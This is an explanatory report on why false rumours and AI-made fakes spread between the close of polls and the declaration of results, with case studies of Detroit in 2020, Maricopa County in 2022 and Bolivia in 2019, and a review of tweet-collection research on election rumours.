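# False rumours and AI fakes between the close of polls and the declaration of results

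## How votes are counted after polls close, and why rumours grow meanwhile

The counting period runs from the close of polls to the declaration, when the election authority announces a winner. It can last a few hours or several weeks. Meanwhile the public has partial figures, forecasts from news organisations and many unofficial stories about how the count is going. Some of these stories are true, but many are false, and in recent elections people have illustrated some of the false ones with AI-generated images, audio or video. Much of the research on these stories concerns the United States, where thousands of local offices run elections under rules that vary by state.

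### From the ballot box to the certified result

According to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is Election Certification?*, workers at each polling place report their totals and deliver the ballots to a central election office after voting ends. Officials keep a record, called the chain of custody, of who holds the ballots at each step. People from more than one party generally help handle the ballots or watch the process, as Eckman, Garrett and Shanton explained in *Federal Election Results* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress.

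Postal ballots need more work before officials can count them. Ballot processing means checking that the voter is eligible, often by comparing signatures, then opening the envelope and sorting the ballot inside, and it produces no totals. If a signature is missing or does not match, many states require officials to contact the voter and allow time for a correction, which Americans call "curing" the ballot. Voters whose eligibility is in doubt, for instance because they turned up at the wrong polling place, cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after settling the doubt.

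Scanners read most American ballots, either at the polling place or centrally. If a ballot is too damaged to scan, staff copy its votes on to a new one and document the copy. Officials publish running totals, which stay unofficial for longer than most viewers suppose. Even figures marked "100% Precincts Reporting" are unofficial, according to *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026), guidance from the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that supports election offices. A precinct can report before all its postal and provisional ballots have been added to the total. Some countries also run a fast, separate preliminary count and publish its unofficial results before the legally binding ones.

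News organisations usually name a winner well before officials finish counting. They project the result from the early count, past voting in each precinct and surveys of people leaving the polls, as Sherman, Jacobson and Czopek explained in *Why days of ballot counting isn't suspicious* (2022), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. These projections have no legal force. People who remember learning the result on election night are mostly remembering a projection, and a good deal of later suspicion comes from mistaking it for the official result. In Britain a returning officer declares each winner aloud, often within hours, but American election night has no such declaration, so projections take its place.

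Officials next conduct the canvass, accounting for every ballot and checking the number of ballots against the number of voters. Most states then audit the machines, typically by comparing a sample of paper records with the electronic totals. Certification, the legal confirmation of the final count, comes last. North Carolina law set 13 November 2026, ten days after the midterm elections, as the date for county boards to authenticate their counts. A board that had worked with "due diligence" but not finished could meet later, according to Protect Democracy's *2026 North Carolina Certification Guide* (2026). A recount can add weeks.

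### Why the wait is longer in some places

Deadlines for postal ballots explain part of the difference. The Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Receipt Deadlines* reports that in July 2026 five US states required postal ballots to arrive before Election Day, 31 required them by Election Day, and 14 states and Washington, D.C. accepted later arrivals with a timely postmark. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld, by five to four, a Mississippi law that accepts ballots up to five days after Election Day. The opposite ruling would have ended late acceptance in those 14 states. The majority held that federal law requires voters to make their choice by Election Day but sets no deadline for receipt, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Watson v. Republican National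 Committee et al* (2026) notes that the Court put the number of states accepting late ballots at roughly 30, because it included every state that counts "at least some" late-arriving absentee ballots. Ballots from soldiers and other citizens abroad often have later deadlines than the rest.

A ruling the other way would not have produced election-night results. PolitiFact pointed out after the judgment that processing and verifying ballots takes weeks even when none arrive late.

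The date when processing may start matters at least as much. The Movement Advancement Project's *Efficient Absentee/Mail Ballot Processing* lists 44 states and Washington, D.C. that allow or require it before Election Day, and six that do neither. Vermont's offices may begin 45 days ahead, according to Ballotpedia, while Pennsylvania's, as of 2022, had to wait until 7 a.m. on Election Day. Florida starts weeks early and therefore reports faster than many smaller states. Permission to start early does not guarantee faster results, though. By 2024, Michigan had given its clerks several extra days but did not require them to use the time, Votebeat (2024) reported.

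Some delays come from the amount of paper to process. In 2024 Maricopa County, Arizona, needed about twice its usual processing time because the ballot ran to two pages, according to Votebeat's *Arizona election results delayed after a long ballot and a court order* (2024). In 2022 voters there dropped off a record 290,000 early ballots on Election Day, which PolitiFact cited as an example of voters slowing the count. Large cities also have more ballots to process. State deadlines for finishing the count vary widely. PolitiFact found that in 2024, 15 states gave local officials one week, 21 gave two weeks, nine gave three, and a few allowed up to four.

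The margin also affects how long the public waits, though it doesn't change how fast votes are counted. NPR's *The real reason it's going to take a while* (2026) puts this ahead of every procedural cause. A news organisation can project a landslide from a fraction of the ballots, but a close race may stay open until nearly all are in. Pennsylvania took four days to reach that point in the 2020 presidential election, and Florida's recount dispute in 2000 lasted 35 days. Recount rules prolong the closest contests further. Michigan recounts automatically when 2,000 votes or fewer separate the candidates, and a losing candidate in Wisconsin may request a recount when the margin is one per cent or less, according to AARP (2024).

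### A lead that disappears

A late-count shift is a change in the lead that happens because ballots counted later favour a different candidate from those counted first. In a hypothetical election, voters cast 600,000 ballots in person and 400,000 by post. Candidate A wins 55 per cent of the in-person vote, which officials count first, and candidate B wins 62 per cent of the postal vote.

| Ballots | Number | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's margin |
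|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In person, counted first | 600,000 | 330,000 | 270,000 | +60,000 |
| Postal, counted later | 400,000 | 152,000 | 248,000 | −96,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 482,000 | 518,000 | −36,000 |

With 60 per cent of ballots counted, A leads by 60,000 votes. The remaining ballots are postal and split 62 to 38 per cent in B's favour, so each one narrows the gap by 0.24 votes on average. The candidates draw level after 250,000 postal ballots, when 85 per cent of all ballots have been counted. B wins by 36,000 without anyone having changed a vote.

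If the office releases its postal totals in batches of 100,000, each release shifts the margin by 24,000 votes in B's favour. This appears as a vertical jump on a chart of the running totals, and it looks more suspicious if it happens at three in the morning. If officials had counted the postal ballots first, B would have led by 96,000 early on, and A's supporters would have seen their candidate narrow the gap but still lose.

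The example also shows why a careful news organisation would wait. B needs more than 57.5 per cent of the postal vote to overtake A. At 62 per cent B wins comfortably, but at 57 per cent A wins by 4,000 votes, so a modest error in estimating how postal voters lean would reverse the projection.

American political scientists call a shift towards the Democrats during the count a "blue shift", and the early Republican lead that precedes it a "red mirage". The Nation's *Buckle Up* explains that Republicans have been more likely to vote on Election Day, and that those votes tend to enter the totals before postal ballots and ballots from large cities. Conspiracy theorists have used such changes of lead to accuse election workers of cheating, according to the Brennan Center's *Official Results* (2024). But these voting patterns make a shift expected, so it is not evidence of fraud, though it does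 not rule fraud out either. A better check is the canvass, when officials compare the number of ballots counted with their records of how many people voted. If they had counted 400,000 postal ballots but their records showed only 380,000 people returning one, they would need to explain the difference.

### Rumours, fakes and old footage

A rumour is a story that is unverified when it spreads and may later prove true or false. *ElectionRumors2022* (Schafer, Duskin and colleagues, 2024), a study of Twitter posts about the 2022 US midterms, distinguishes rumours from misinformation and disinformation. Misinformation is inaccurate information, which people may pass on believing it is true. Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose, for money or political gain. A single story can be all three in turn, as when a voter misreads a procedure and posts about it,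 a campaign amplifies the post knowing it is wrong, and thousands of people sincerely repeat it.

Researchers prefer the word "rumour" for claims about a count still in progress because nobody may yet know whether a claim is true or why someone posted it. Schafer and colleagues kept only rumours that were unsubstantiated or that authoritative sources contradicted, which gave them 135 rumours and 1.81 million posts. Their data therefore cannot show what share of rumours about a count turn out to be true.

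Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event. Recycled footage is real footage presented with a false place, date or meaning, such as a clip from one country's election used as proof of fraud in another's. A "cheap fake" is a cruder edit, such as a video that someone has slowed down or cut out of context. Alex Mahadevan, who ran a media-literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, told GovTech's *Election Day* (2022) that cheap fakes were becoming more common while deepfakes were still too immature to have much effect, but his assessment of deepfakes is now out of date.

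### The theory of rumour

Two older works supply most of the theory. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people discussing it (i) multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence (a):

R ~ i × a

The formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so it predicts no rumour where either is zero. Neither has a natural unit, so the formula can predict whether rumour will rise or fall, but not by how much.

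The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in *Improvised News* (1966), treated rumour as collective problem-solving. People in an ambiguous situation pool what they know until they have an interpretation they can act on, and they do so most when they want more news than trusted sources supply. Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues stress in *New Election, Same Old Story* (2026) that, in Shibutani's account, communities build a rumour together as they talk rather than passing it along ready-made.

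A contested count meets these accounts' conditions for rumour, since the stakes are high and official news arrives in fragments. But the formula also predicts little rumour during a slow count in a lopsided race, because hardly anyone doubts the outcome, which suggests that waiting alone does not cause rumours. Close races combine long waits with high stakes and angry losers, so if rumours accompany long waits, the cause could be the closeness of the race rather than the delay. One comparison of US states in 2020, which Schafer and colleagues cite, comes closer to isolating the effect of delay, since it found more rumours where the law slowed the count.

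Some rumours also start before the wait that supposedly causes them. Sherman and colleagues reported that on 7 November 2022, the day before the midterms, the American commentator Michael Knowles told his followers that the longer the count took, the less they should believe the result. Morgan Wack, then a graduate researcher at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact that people sow doubt in advance, then point to an ordinary delay as the moment when someone must have stuffed the ballots or switched the votes. A faster count would remove that pretext but not their motive for spreading doubt.

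Direct evidence on when rumours spread around the close of polls is limited. Bret Schafer, who tracked foreign state media for the German Marshall Fund, told GovTech in 2022 that Election Day itself tended to be quiet, but that things became "a little bit wild" that night and in the days after. This was an expert's impression, mainly of foreign messaging. Schafer and his colleagues also collected posts, but Twitter throttled their collection throughout 7 and 8 November 2022, and they estimate that a fifth of retweets are missing for the week ending on Election Day. They do not expect the gap to have changed which topics they captured, but it makes it hard to tell from their data exactly when rumours took off.

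### Claims that belong to the count

*An Election Rumoring Timeline*, by Starbird, McClure Haughey and colleagues at the University of Washington, divides a US election into eight overlapping phases, from the quiet years between elections to the inauguration. They wrote it about two months before the 2024 presidential election, as a forecast based on earlier cases. Early phases produce rumours about voter rolls and about ballots found in a bin. The counting phase has its own rumours, most of which start from something that really happened. The table pairs routine events with common suspicions about them, and also draws on the Brennan Center and on Sherman and colleagues.

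| Routine event | Common suspicion |
|---|---|
| Workers move ballots to a central office, sometimes in rented vehicles | Someone is bringing in fake ballots |
| A technician downloads data from a voting machine | Someone is changing the totals |
| An office adds a large batch of postal votes | A "ballot dump" |
| The lead changes hands | Election workers are cheating |
| Big cities finish after rural areas | Officials there are adding the votes their party needs |
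| A live stream shows an unfamiliar procedure | The camera has caught a fraud |

Officials provide live streams and volunteer observers to build trust, but these also give people who do not know the procedures many things to misread.

These rumours change little from one election to the next. Prochaska and colleagues examined 568 rumours from 2020 and 2022 and found that most combine an actor, an object and an action, often with a setting, such as election officials delivering suitcases of ballots in the middle of the night. In late October 2026, PBS News was again explaining "ballot dumps" and "suitcases" to voters in *When will we know 2026 midterm election results?* (2026), along with the claim that only Democratic-led cities take days to count.

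Certification is the next phase. Starbird and colleagues expect rumours to pick up again around the certification dates for key races, and they think campaigners will probably reuse false rumours from earlier phases as grounds for refusing to certify. By the time they wrote, every attempt by officials to refuse had failed, some in court.

### Four reasons to expect trouble

Researchers and officials give four reasons to think the counting period is unusually vulnerable. All are plausible, and each can be tested against actual elections.

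One reason rumours grow during the count is that the evidence to refute them does not exist yet. Nobody can answer a claim about invented votes with the reconciled total until officials have reconciled it. Bret Schafer told GovTech that "absence of information is a very bad thing around elections" because others quickly fill the gap. If this is right, rumours should subside once a final figure appears. But this does not explain every rumour, since a video from another country's election can be refuted within minutes, whatever the state of the count.

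Election officials are at their busiest during the count, so the people best placed to explain an oddity have the least time to do it. Stephen Richer, a Republican who formerly ran elections in Maricopa County, told NPR that he had more than a million ballots to count, too few workers, and a phone full of people calling staff corrupt. "Those days, those were hell for me," he said. Offices that prepare explanations beforehand should therefore fare better than those that improvise.

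*Losing sides want an explanation.* Starbird and colleagues expect more rumours from the losing side, especially when the loss is a surprise, and most of all from voters who already believe that elections are rigged. If they are right, rumours should depend more on who is losing than on how long the count takes. A side that spent months preparing claims of fraud should drop them once it learns it has won, even if some states are still counting.

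*Pressure can still stop or alter the count.* Rumours can damage trust even after an election is over, but during the count they can also bring a crowd to the building or a lawyer to court, as happened in Detroit in 2020. Confrontations then provide material for new rumours. If this helps explain why rumours grow during the count, they should include demands that depend on who is ahead. A candidate with a shrinking lead gains from stopping the count, while one who is catching up needs it to continue.

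## Detroit in 2020 and Maricopa County in 2022

On 4 November 2020, the day after the US presidential election, a crowd in Detroit tried to stop the count of the city's postal ballots at the TCF Center, a downtown convention hall. The city had more than 170,000 postal ballots, about two-thirds of all its votes, because many people avoided polling places during the pandemic. Michigan law did not yet let officials start counting before Election Day. Daniel Baxter, who supervised the work, told GPB (2024), a public broadcaster, that a batch arrived at three or four in the morning because some ballots took longer to deliver than others.

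### A night and a day at the TCF Center

In Michigan, parties and some other groups may send "challengers" into a counting room, where they can dispute a voter's eligibility or the way workers handle a ballot. Each party could have up to 134 challengers in the TCF Center at a time. First Draft, a group that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, logged the appeals for volunteers as they appeared, and Model D's *A timeline of how information regarding TCF Center spread* reproduces them. The table adds times from other accounts of the day.

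| 4 November 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:28 a.m. | Andy Levin, a Democratic congressman, appeals on Facebook for more challengers |
| 2:40 a.m. | A Republican poll watcher films a man unloading a van outside the hall |
| 3 to 4 a.m. | Late deliveries of ballots arrive |
| 7:15 a.m. | A local Republican committee posts that it needs "emergency help" |
| 11:25 a.m. | An email tells Republican voters to go to the hall immediately |
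| 2:02 p.m. | Mike Roman, a Trump campaign official, posts a video that he presents as challengers being thrown out |
| Afternoon | The Trump campaign asks a court to halt the count |
| Evening | The Associated Press projects that Joe Biden has won Michigan |

The Democrats appealed for volunteers first, after Republican challengers had begun arriving in large numbers. One post mentioned 60 at midnight. Republican appeals followed the next morning, when several local groups passed on a text from a Trump field director asking for help "to protect our lead". Trump was still ahead in Michigan at dawn, but Detroit votes heavily Democratic and its postal ballots were bound to reduce his lead. The text presented this ordinary shift in the late count as something volunteers should prevent.

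An election worker named Fortman told Michigan Public (2020) that on Wednesday, after many states had released initial results, she saw "direct harassment of the poll workers" inside the hall, mostly by people who had checked in as Republican challengers. According to the legal-affairs site Just Security, an election official similarly told prosecutors that a large number of untrained people flooded in and made aggressive challenges as Biden began to take the lead. Polls had closed less than a day earlier, so the trouble coincided with the change of lead rather than with a long delay.

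Both parties seem to have exceeded their limit of 134 challengers. When the hall reached capacity, staff ordered some challengers to leave and refused to admit others. Hundreds of people gathered, and some pounded on the windows and chanted "Stop the count!" In Arizona, where Trump was behind and gaining, his supporters shouted "Count that vote!" Snopes' *Live Updates* (2020) confirmed that the videos of both crowds were real. The crowds made opposite demands about the same kind of delay, which would make sense if people cared mainly about who was ahead.

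### The wagon and the cardboard

The man in the 2:40 a.m. video unloaded a black case from a white van and wheeled it into the hall on a wagon. Kellye SoRelle, a Texas lawyer and member of Lawyers for Trump, filmed him. The narrator said that the polls had closed "and yet we have a box". Michigan's deadline for returning postal ballots had been 8 p.m., so the remark implied that someone was smuggling in late ballots.

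Hendrickson (2020), in *No evidence ballots were smuggled into Detroit counting hub*, found that the man in the video was a photographer for the local television station WXYZ, bringing in equipment for a 12-hour shift. The conservative site Texas Scorecard had published the video that Wednesday along with pictures of suitcases and coolers. Two men with suitcases were correspondents for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, and the coolers appeared to hold food for election workers, who could not leave during their long shifts. The reporter who wrote the article told Hendrickson that he did not know what was in the suitcases or coolers. The pictures were all genuine, and the article only suggested what the luggage might contain.

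Others stated that suggestion more firmly as they passed it on. Texas Scorecard had written that the box "may have been a ballot box". SoRelle told the YouTube host Steven Crowder that she could not say for sure what was in the wagon, but she and his team still accused officials of hiding something. When the liberal watchdog group Media Matters published *Right-wing “wagon” conspiracy theory goes bust in Michigan vote count*, Crowder's livestream had nearly 4.5 million views and his Twitter clip, which Twitter had not labelled, had more than a million. Eric Trump, the president's son, also shared the smuggling claim. A reporter at WXYZ (2020) replied that night, "The 'ballot thief' was my photographer." The station published a full correction early on Thursday, about a day after SoRelle had filmed the van.

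Prochaska and colleagues begin their account with this video and write that rumours on social media drove the events at the hall. The timing makes this a doubtful explanation of how the crowd first formed. Republican groups were calling people in by 7:15 a.m., and none of the appeals that First Draft logged mentions a van or a case. Media Matters described the story as spreading on Wednesday night, when the count was nearly over. The video probably did more to persuade people elsewhere that the crowd had been right than to draw the crowd in the first place.

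A second story began when workers taped cardboard over some of the windows, which conservative outlets presented as a cover-up. Lawrence Garcia, a lawyer for the city, told CNN (2020) that workers sitting near the glass had objected to people outside filming them and their paperwork, which contained voters' private details. Hundreds of challengers from both parties and dozens of reporters were still in the room, and people outside could see in through other windows. Four years later, Baxter told GPB that the cardboard was a "bad call" and that he had made sure it came down.

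Officials could explain the cardboard before the count was final, and the Fox News reporter Matt Finn gave the correct explanation on Tucker Carlson's programme on Wednesday evening. Later that night another Fox presenter, Shannon Bream, asked on air why anyone would board up the windows, and neither Fox's online story nor Breitbart's gave the reason. Trump shared the Breitbart article, and on Thursday it ranked first among all links on Facebook by interactions over the previous 24 hours. This story spread after its explanation had aired on national television, whereas some false stories about a count persist because nobody can yet disprove them.

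### The lawsuit and the later inquiries

According to Stanford's *COVID-Related Election Litigation Tracker*, the Trump campaign asked the court to halt Michigan's count until its inspectors could be present at the counting boards and its challengers could review security footage of ballot drop boxes. It filed the suit hours before workers counted the last ballots. WKAR's *Trump Campaign Loses Legal Challenge Over Ballot Counting* (2020) reports that Judge Cynthia Stephens said at Thursday's hearing, "The essence of the count is completed." She added that the campaign seemed to have sued the wrong official, since the dispute concerned local election offices.

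The judge issued her written opinion on Friday. According to the state's lawyers, in the Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Court of Claims Issues Opinion Denying Trump Campaign's Requests* (2020), she found the claims to be hearsay. The Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order* (2021) later dismissed the case as moot, without a trial on whether officials had wrongly excluded the challenger who sued alongside the campaign.

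Some of the challengers' complaints had substance. The Michigan Senate's *Report on the November 2020 Election in Michigan* presents the findings of a Republican-led committee that took testimony from almost 90 people about the election across the state. Before the election, a court settlement had confirmed that challengers could come within six feet of workers when necessary. Many of Detroit's workers had finished their training by then and did not know about the settlement, and they had reason to keep people at a distance during a pandemic. Republicans had also trained their volunteers to challenge ballots, while Democrats had told theirs never to challenge any, so each side thought the other was misbehaving.

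The committee nevertheless found no evidence of fraud at the hall. It blamed the city for poor recruitment and training. It also blamed Republican officials and some nominally independent challengers for calling on untrained people to "descend on the location" and stop a supposed theft. Its members had strong political reasons to find fraud, which makes its account the most persuasive of the later ones.

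Prosecutors alleged in a court filing unsealed in 2024 that a Trump campaign employee told a colleague to "make them riot" after hearing that the scene might turn into unrest like that in Florida in 2000 (Bridge Michigan, 2024). They also alleged that the employee asked for options to file a lawsuit. The prosecution ended before trial, so no court tested these allegations. If they are accurate, some of the pressure on the count came from people who wanted disorder regardless of what the crowd believed about the ballots.

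Claims of fraud continued after the final result. Trump cited the early-morning delivery as evidence, saying that "nobody knew where they came from", although Baxter told GPB that no one had asked him at the time. In February 2021, three months after the count, real footage again led to a fraud claim when the editor of the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site, released security video from the hall showing a white van arriving during the night. The Washington Times (2021), a conservative newspaper, interviewed two Detroit officials, checked court records and concluded that the claim did not hold up. The van's crew had been working late, in the busiest election for ballot handling in the state's history.

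### Three rumours from Arizona

In the 2022 midterms the largest rumours came from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and most of Arizona's voters. Many Republicans there already distrusted the county. In 2020 a false rumour had spread that officials handed out Sharpie pens to spoil conservative ballots, and an unofficial "audit" in 2021 prolonged the suspicion. The Republican candidate for governor, Kari Lake, had promoted theories that Democrats rigged elections. Her opponent, Katie Hobbs, held a senior election post during the campaign as Arizona's secretary of state.

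*The tabulators.* The biggest rumour, with 224,384 tweets in the collection built by Schafer and colleagues, started from a true report. From about 6:20 a.m. on Election Day, tabulators (the scanners that read ballots at polling places) were rejecting ballots. Tyler Bowyer, an executive at the conservative group Turning Point USA, posted a video of a poll worker explaining the problem and told voters to stay in line. Minutes later Charlie Kirk, the group's founder, posted the same video with a similarly neutral caption and received 14,719 retweets. Their followers responded with accusations of foul play, and some recalled the Sharpies. Kirk later called the problem "manufactured chaos", and Senator Ted Cruz hinted that Hobbs was behind it.

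The fault lay mainly with the printers that Maricopa County uses to print each voter's ballot at the polling place. Some left marks too faint for the tabulators to read. Ruth McGregor, a former chief justice of Arizona, investigated for the county attorney and concluded in 2023 that a longer ballot on heavier paper had exceeded what those printers could handle. The failure affected Republicans more because they were more likely to vote in person on Election Day. That made the rumour more plausible than the one about the wagon, but it was not evidence that the failure was deliberate.

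The county let voters place rejected ballots in a secure compartment called Box 3, and officials would count them later at a central site downtown. Kelli Ward, the state Republican Party chair, told her followers not to use it. Lake posted the story of a man named Larry, who had waited an hour and a half and then refused to put his ballot in Box 3 because he thought officials would throw it away. A rumour about the count had begun to affect voting while the polls were still open. Local officials had reported the fault quickly and rebutted the claims of rigging, according to the Associated Press' *Mishaps, distrust spur Election Day misinformation* (2022), but the claims still spread from fringe websites to the large platforms.

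Another 105,951 tweets concerned the speed of the count. Most asked how Florida, with millions more ballots and a hurricane approaching, could finish in hours while Arizona took days. Many users concluded that Democrats were delaying the count to "find" ballots. One widely quoted list compared each state's progress with its population but gave Arizona's population as 1.6 million, when it was more than seven million.

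Arizona was slower than Florida largely because voters in Maricopa County dropped off roughly 290,000 postal ballots on Election Day, over 70 per cent more than in 2020. Those ballots arrived together at the end of the day, and officials still had to process them all, whereas Florida had processed most of its postal ballots beforehand. Florida's main races were also lopsided, so few people cared about its last ballots, while Hobbs won in Arizona by only about 17,000 votes.

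Schafer and colleagues suggest that voters may have kept their ballots until the last day because they had heard rumours about fraud in postal voting and at drop boxes, but they did not test this. If they are right, distrust of postal voting helped to slow the count, and the slow count then gave people another reason for distrust. The Associated Press reported that posts claiming Democrats would use slow counts to rig results rose sharply on the Monday and Tuesday of election week, before there was any delay.

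*The early graphic.* The third rumour, with 51,312 tweets, concerned a television graphic that showed Hobbs as the winner before the election. In late October, the Phoenix station Fox 10 was testing its election-night graphics with invented numbers and aired one by mistake. To people who expected fraud, it looked like a leaked result that had been fixed in advance. There were no real results yet to refute the rumour, but the station could explain the mistake at once.

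Only the comparison with Florida depended on a count in progress, since the graphic appeared before Election Day and the tabulators failed while people were still voting. A collection of "election rumours" is therefore weaker evidence about the counting period than its size suggests, unless someone sorts the rumours by when they began.

### What the two collections contain

Most of these figures come from two collections of tweets that University of Washington researchers built, one for 2020 and one for 2022. For the first, they gathered more than a billion tweets between August and December 2020 and sorted 32.4 million of them into 455 rumours. The second is much smaller and covers September to the start of December 2022.

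To build the 2022 collection, Schafer and colleagues first used software to gather 446 million tweets containing words such as "ballot", "fraud" and "tabulator". Fifteen undergraduates searched Twitter in daily shifts for possible rumours, and a team of 17 researchers investigated what they found and wrote a search query for each rumour. Early in 2023 three researchers reviewed the list, removed duplicates and compared each claim with news reports, fact-checks and official statements. To test a query, they read its ten most-retweeted results and ten others chosen at random, and rewrote it if too many were irrelevant. In the final collection, 99 per cent of the popular tweets and 96 per cent of the random ones belonged to the right rumour.

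| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rumours | 455 | 135 |
| Tweets | 32.4 million | 1.81 million |
| State named most often, as a share of tweets naming any state | Michigan, 22.0% | Arizona, 34.7% |
| Tweets linking to another website | 30.3% | 15.1% |
| Tweets with an uploaded picture or video | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Share of retweets won by the top 1% of accounts | 86% | 84% |
| Share of retweets won by the top 0.1% of accounts | 58% | 40% |

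The checks show that the tweets are relevant, but not how many relevant ones are missing. Schafer and colleagues estimated the loss by comparing the rise in a tweet's retweet count between their first and last sighting of it with the number of retweets they had captured. By that measure they missed 12 per cent overall, and more in election week. They covered only rumours that spread mainly in English on Twitter, so what people said on Facebook, in private messages or in Spanish is absent. They also left out rumours about candidates that were unrelated to the voting process.

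Schafer and colleagues also found tweets by searching for words, so they could have missed a rumour that spread as a picture with little or no text. This seriously limits the collection's use for studying AI-made images. Uploaded pictures and videos became more common between the two elections, but the team did not sort them into genuine, edited and synthetic.

About 79 per cent of the posts in 2022 came from accounts that the researchers classed as right-leaning. Over half of those posts concerned Arizona, compared with 14.7 per cent of posts from left-leaning accounts. This difference is roughly what one would expect if losing produces rumours, since Lake lost. However, right-leaning users were already spreading the tabulator story on the morning of Election Day, before any candidate had lost, so their existing distrust explains those first hours better than the result does.

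### Weeks in 2020, about a day in 2022

Rumours lasted much longer after the 2020 presidential election, when people engaged heavily with them for several weeks after Election Day. In 2022 the daily number of tweets about them peaked sharply around Election Day, then fell to less than a fifth of that peak in about 24 hours. Twitter was throttling the researchers' data collection at the time, but the missing data are unlikely to have created this drop, because the true peak was probably higher than the recorded one and the fall steeper.

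In neither year did the length of the wait for results match how long the rumours lasted. Rumours did not stay at a high level in 2022, so waiting alone was not enough to sustain them. Arizona was still counting, and the Associated Press did not project a winner in the governor's race until 14 November, six days after the vote. Control of the House of Representatives took even longer to settle. In 2020, news organisations projected Biden's victory on 7 November, but the rumours went on for weeks afterwards.

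One difference is that Trump spent those weeks in 2020 insisting that he had won, with help from lawyers, state politicians and much of the conservative media. Lake also disputed her defeat, but she was a candidate in a single state. The stakes differed too, since a presidential election has one national result and the midterms have hundreds of smaller ones. Two elections are too few to separate these explanations, and Schafer and colleagues make no causal claim about the change.

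Within this fall in volume, rumours rose and faded at different speeds. The tabulator story came and went so quickly that the researchers plotted it by the minute, while they plotted the Florida comparison by the hour. People could complain about broken machines as soon as voting started, but they could compare the two states' progress only after counting had begun. Election Day seems to produce a large, brief burst of stories about problems at polling places. The count adds fewer, but in 2022 these could last as long as the figures kept changing.

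A small number of accounts received most of the attention in both years. In 2022 the top 0.1 per cent, which would be about 430 accounts if the calculation covers everyone in the collection, received 40 per cent of all retweets, down from 58 per cent in 2020. The top 1 per cent's share was almost the same as in 2020. The posts by Kirk, Cruz and Bowyer had 25,229 retweets in total, about 11 per cent of the whole tabulator rumour.

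Ordinary voters supplied some of the material that those few hundred people spread. Bowyer's video came from a voter in a queue, and many of Lake's posts passed on what voters had told her. Her posts about voters' experiences made up another of the year's largest rumours, with 110,681 tweets, though she made few direct accusations in them herself. Schafer and colleagues describe this as an informal collaboration, in which ordinary people supply incidents and prominent accounts choose which ones reach a large audience. They do not report how concentrated retweets are on Twitter generally, so it is unclear from their figures whether election rumours depend on prominent accounts more than other subjects do.

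### The same parts in new stories

Prochaska and colleagues combined the two collections to find out how much the rumours had in common. They removed rumours that were off topic or too unclear to interpret, leaving 568 of the original 590. An OpenAI language model summarised each rumour from up to 1,000 tweets, half of them chosen for popularity and half at random. Two researchers then marked which recurring elements appeared in each rumour, with the help of the tweets' most common words, and a third settled disagreements.

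They treated an actor, an object and an action as the core of a rumour. A rumour could also include a setting or a remedy, such as the demand in Detroit to stop the count.

| Element | Share of the 568 rumours |
|---|---:|
| An actor | 96.5% |
| A setting | 74.8% |
| A suggested remedy | 70.8% |
| Actor, object and action together | 69.9% |

The remaining 30 per cent lacked at least one of the three main parts, most often the object. A rumour that activists were intimidating voters in North Carolina, for example, involved no ballot or machine. The share with a remedy is more striking than the share with an actor, because most of these stories included a proposed response, such as demanding a recount, suing or abolishing postal voting. Some remedies could affect the election under way, while others were changes to the law that the rumour's supporters already wanted.

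Prochaska and colleagues argue that the pattern has "substantial predictive utility". It predicts the kind of accusation much better than its timing or size. Anyone who knew the list could have guessed that a night-time delivery to a counting hall in a large Democratic city, or a sudden jump in the totals, would attract suspicion, and officials could have prepared an explanation for each. But they could not have foreseen from the list that a photographer would arrive with a wagon at 2:40 a.m., or which of a hundred strange sights would reach millions of people.

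Even that claim needs a stricter test. The researchers drew their categories from the same rumours they went on to count, and they did not try the categories on a later election or compare rumours with ordinary news. A true report that a clerk posted ballots late also has an actor, an object and an action, so finding all three does little to distinguish a rumour from any other election story. The method may also have exaggerated the pattern, because the researchers instructed the language model to look for the people involved and what they had supposedly done. They acknowledge that the model may have overemphasised such elements, and that its summaries often obscured rumours based on images or charts.

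The specific accusations also change between elections. Claims about non-citizens voting were a negligible part of the 2020 collection but a major source of rumours in 2024. For 2026, the researchers expected rumours that immigration agents would be at polling places to intimidate voters. Their older data includes similar rumours, but they thought people would find the 2026 ones more believable because of what the agents had done since 2024.

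## Interrupted counts in Bolivia in 2019 and Honduras in 2025

Officials in Detroit and Phoenix counted slowly, but they kept publishing results. In October 2019 Bolivia's electoral authority stopped publishing results for almost a day. When it resumed, the results showed the president winning outright, where earlier they had shown him facing a second round. Honduras took 24 days to declare a winner after its election of 30 November 2025, and its results system failed repeatedly during that time. People in both countries had better grounds for suspicion than the Americans who mistook a photographer's equipment for a ballot box, so it is harder to tell which of their claims were false.

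### Bolivia's missing day

Evo Morales first won Bolivia's presidency in 2005, and in 2019 he sought a fourth term, although the constitution allowed only two. In a 2016 referendum, voters had rejected his proposal to abolish the limit. He could stand only because the country's highest court ruled that term limits violated an international human rights convention.

Morales led the polls, but finishing first would not guarantee him another term. Because he won less than half the vote, he needed to beat the runner-up, Carlos Mesa, by ten percentage points to avoid a second round, which was likely to be close. The table follows the chronology in Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez's *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (2022), a study of four disputed counts.

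| 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 7:40 p.m. | The authority posts its last update of the preliminary count online |
| 7:50 p.m. | Officials report that Morales leads by 7.87 points, with about 83% of voting booths counted |
| 8:07 p.m. | Staff stop verifying results for the night |
| 21 October, evening | The authority announces a lead of 10.15 points |
| 25 October | Final result: Morales 47.08%, Mesa 36.51%, a lead of 10.57 points |
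| 10 November | Morales agrees to a new election, then resigns |

If all booths were the same size, Morales needed to win the remaining 17 per cent of booths by about 20 points to reach a ten-point lead. He did slightly better, and in the final totals he was about 35,000 votes over the threshold, out of 6.1 million.

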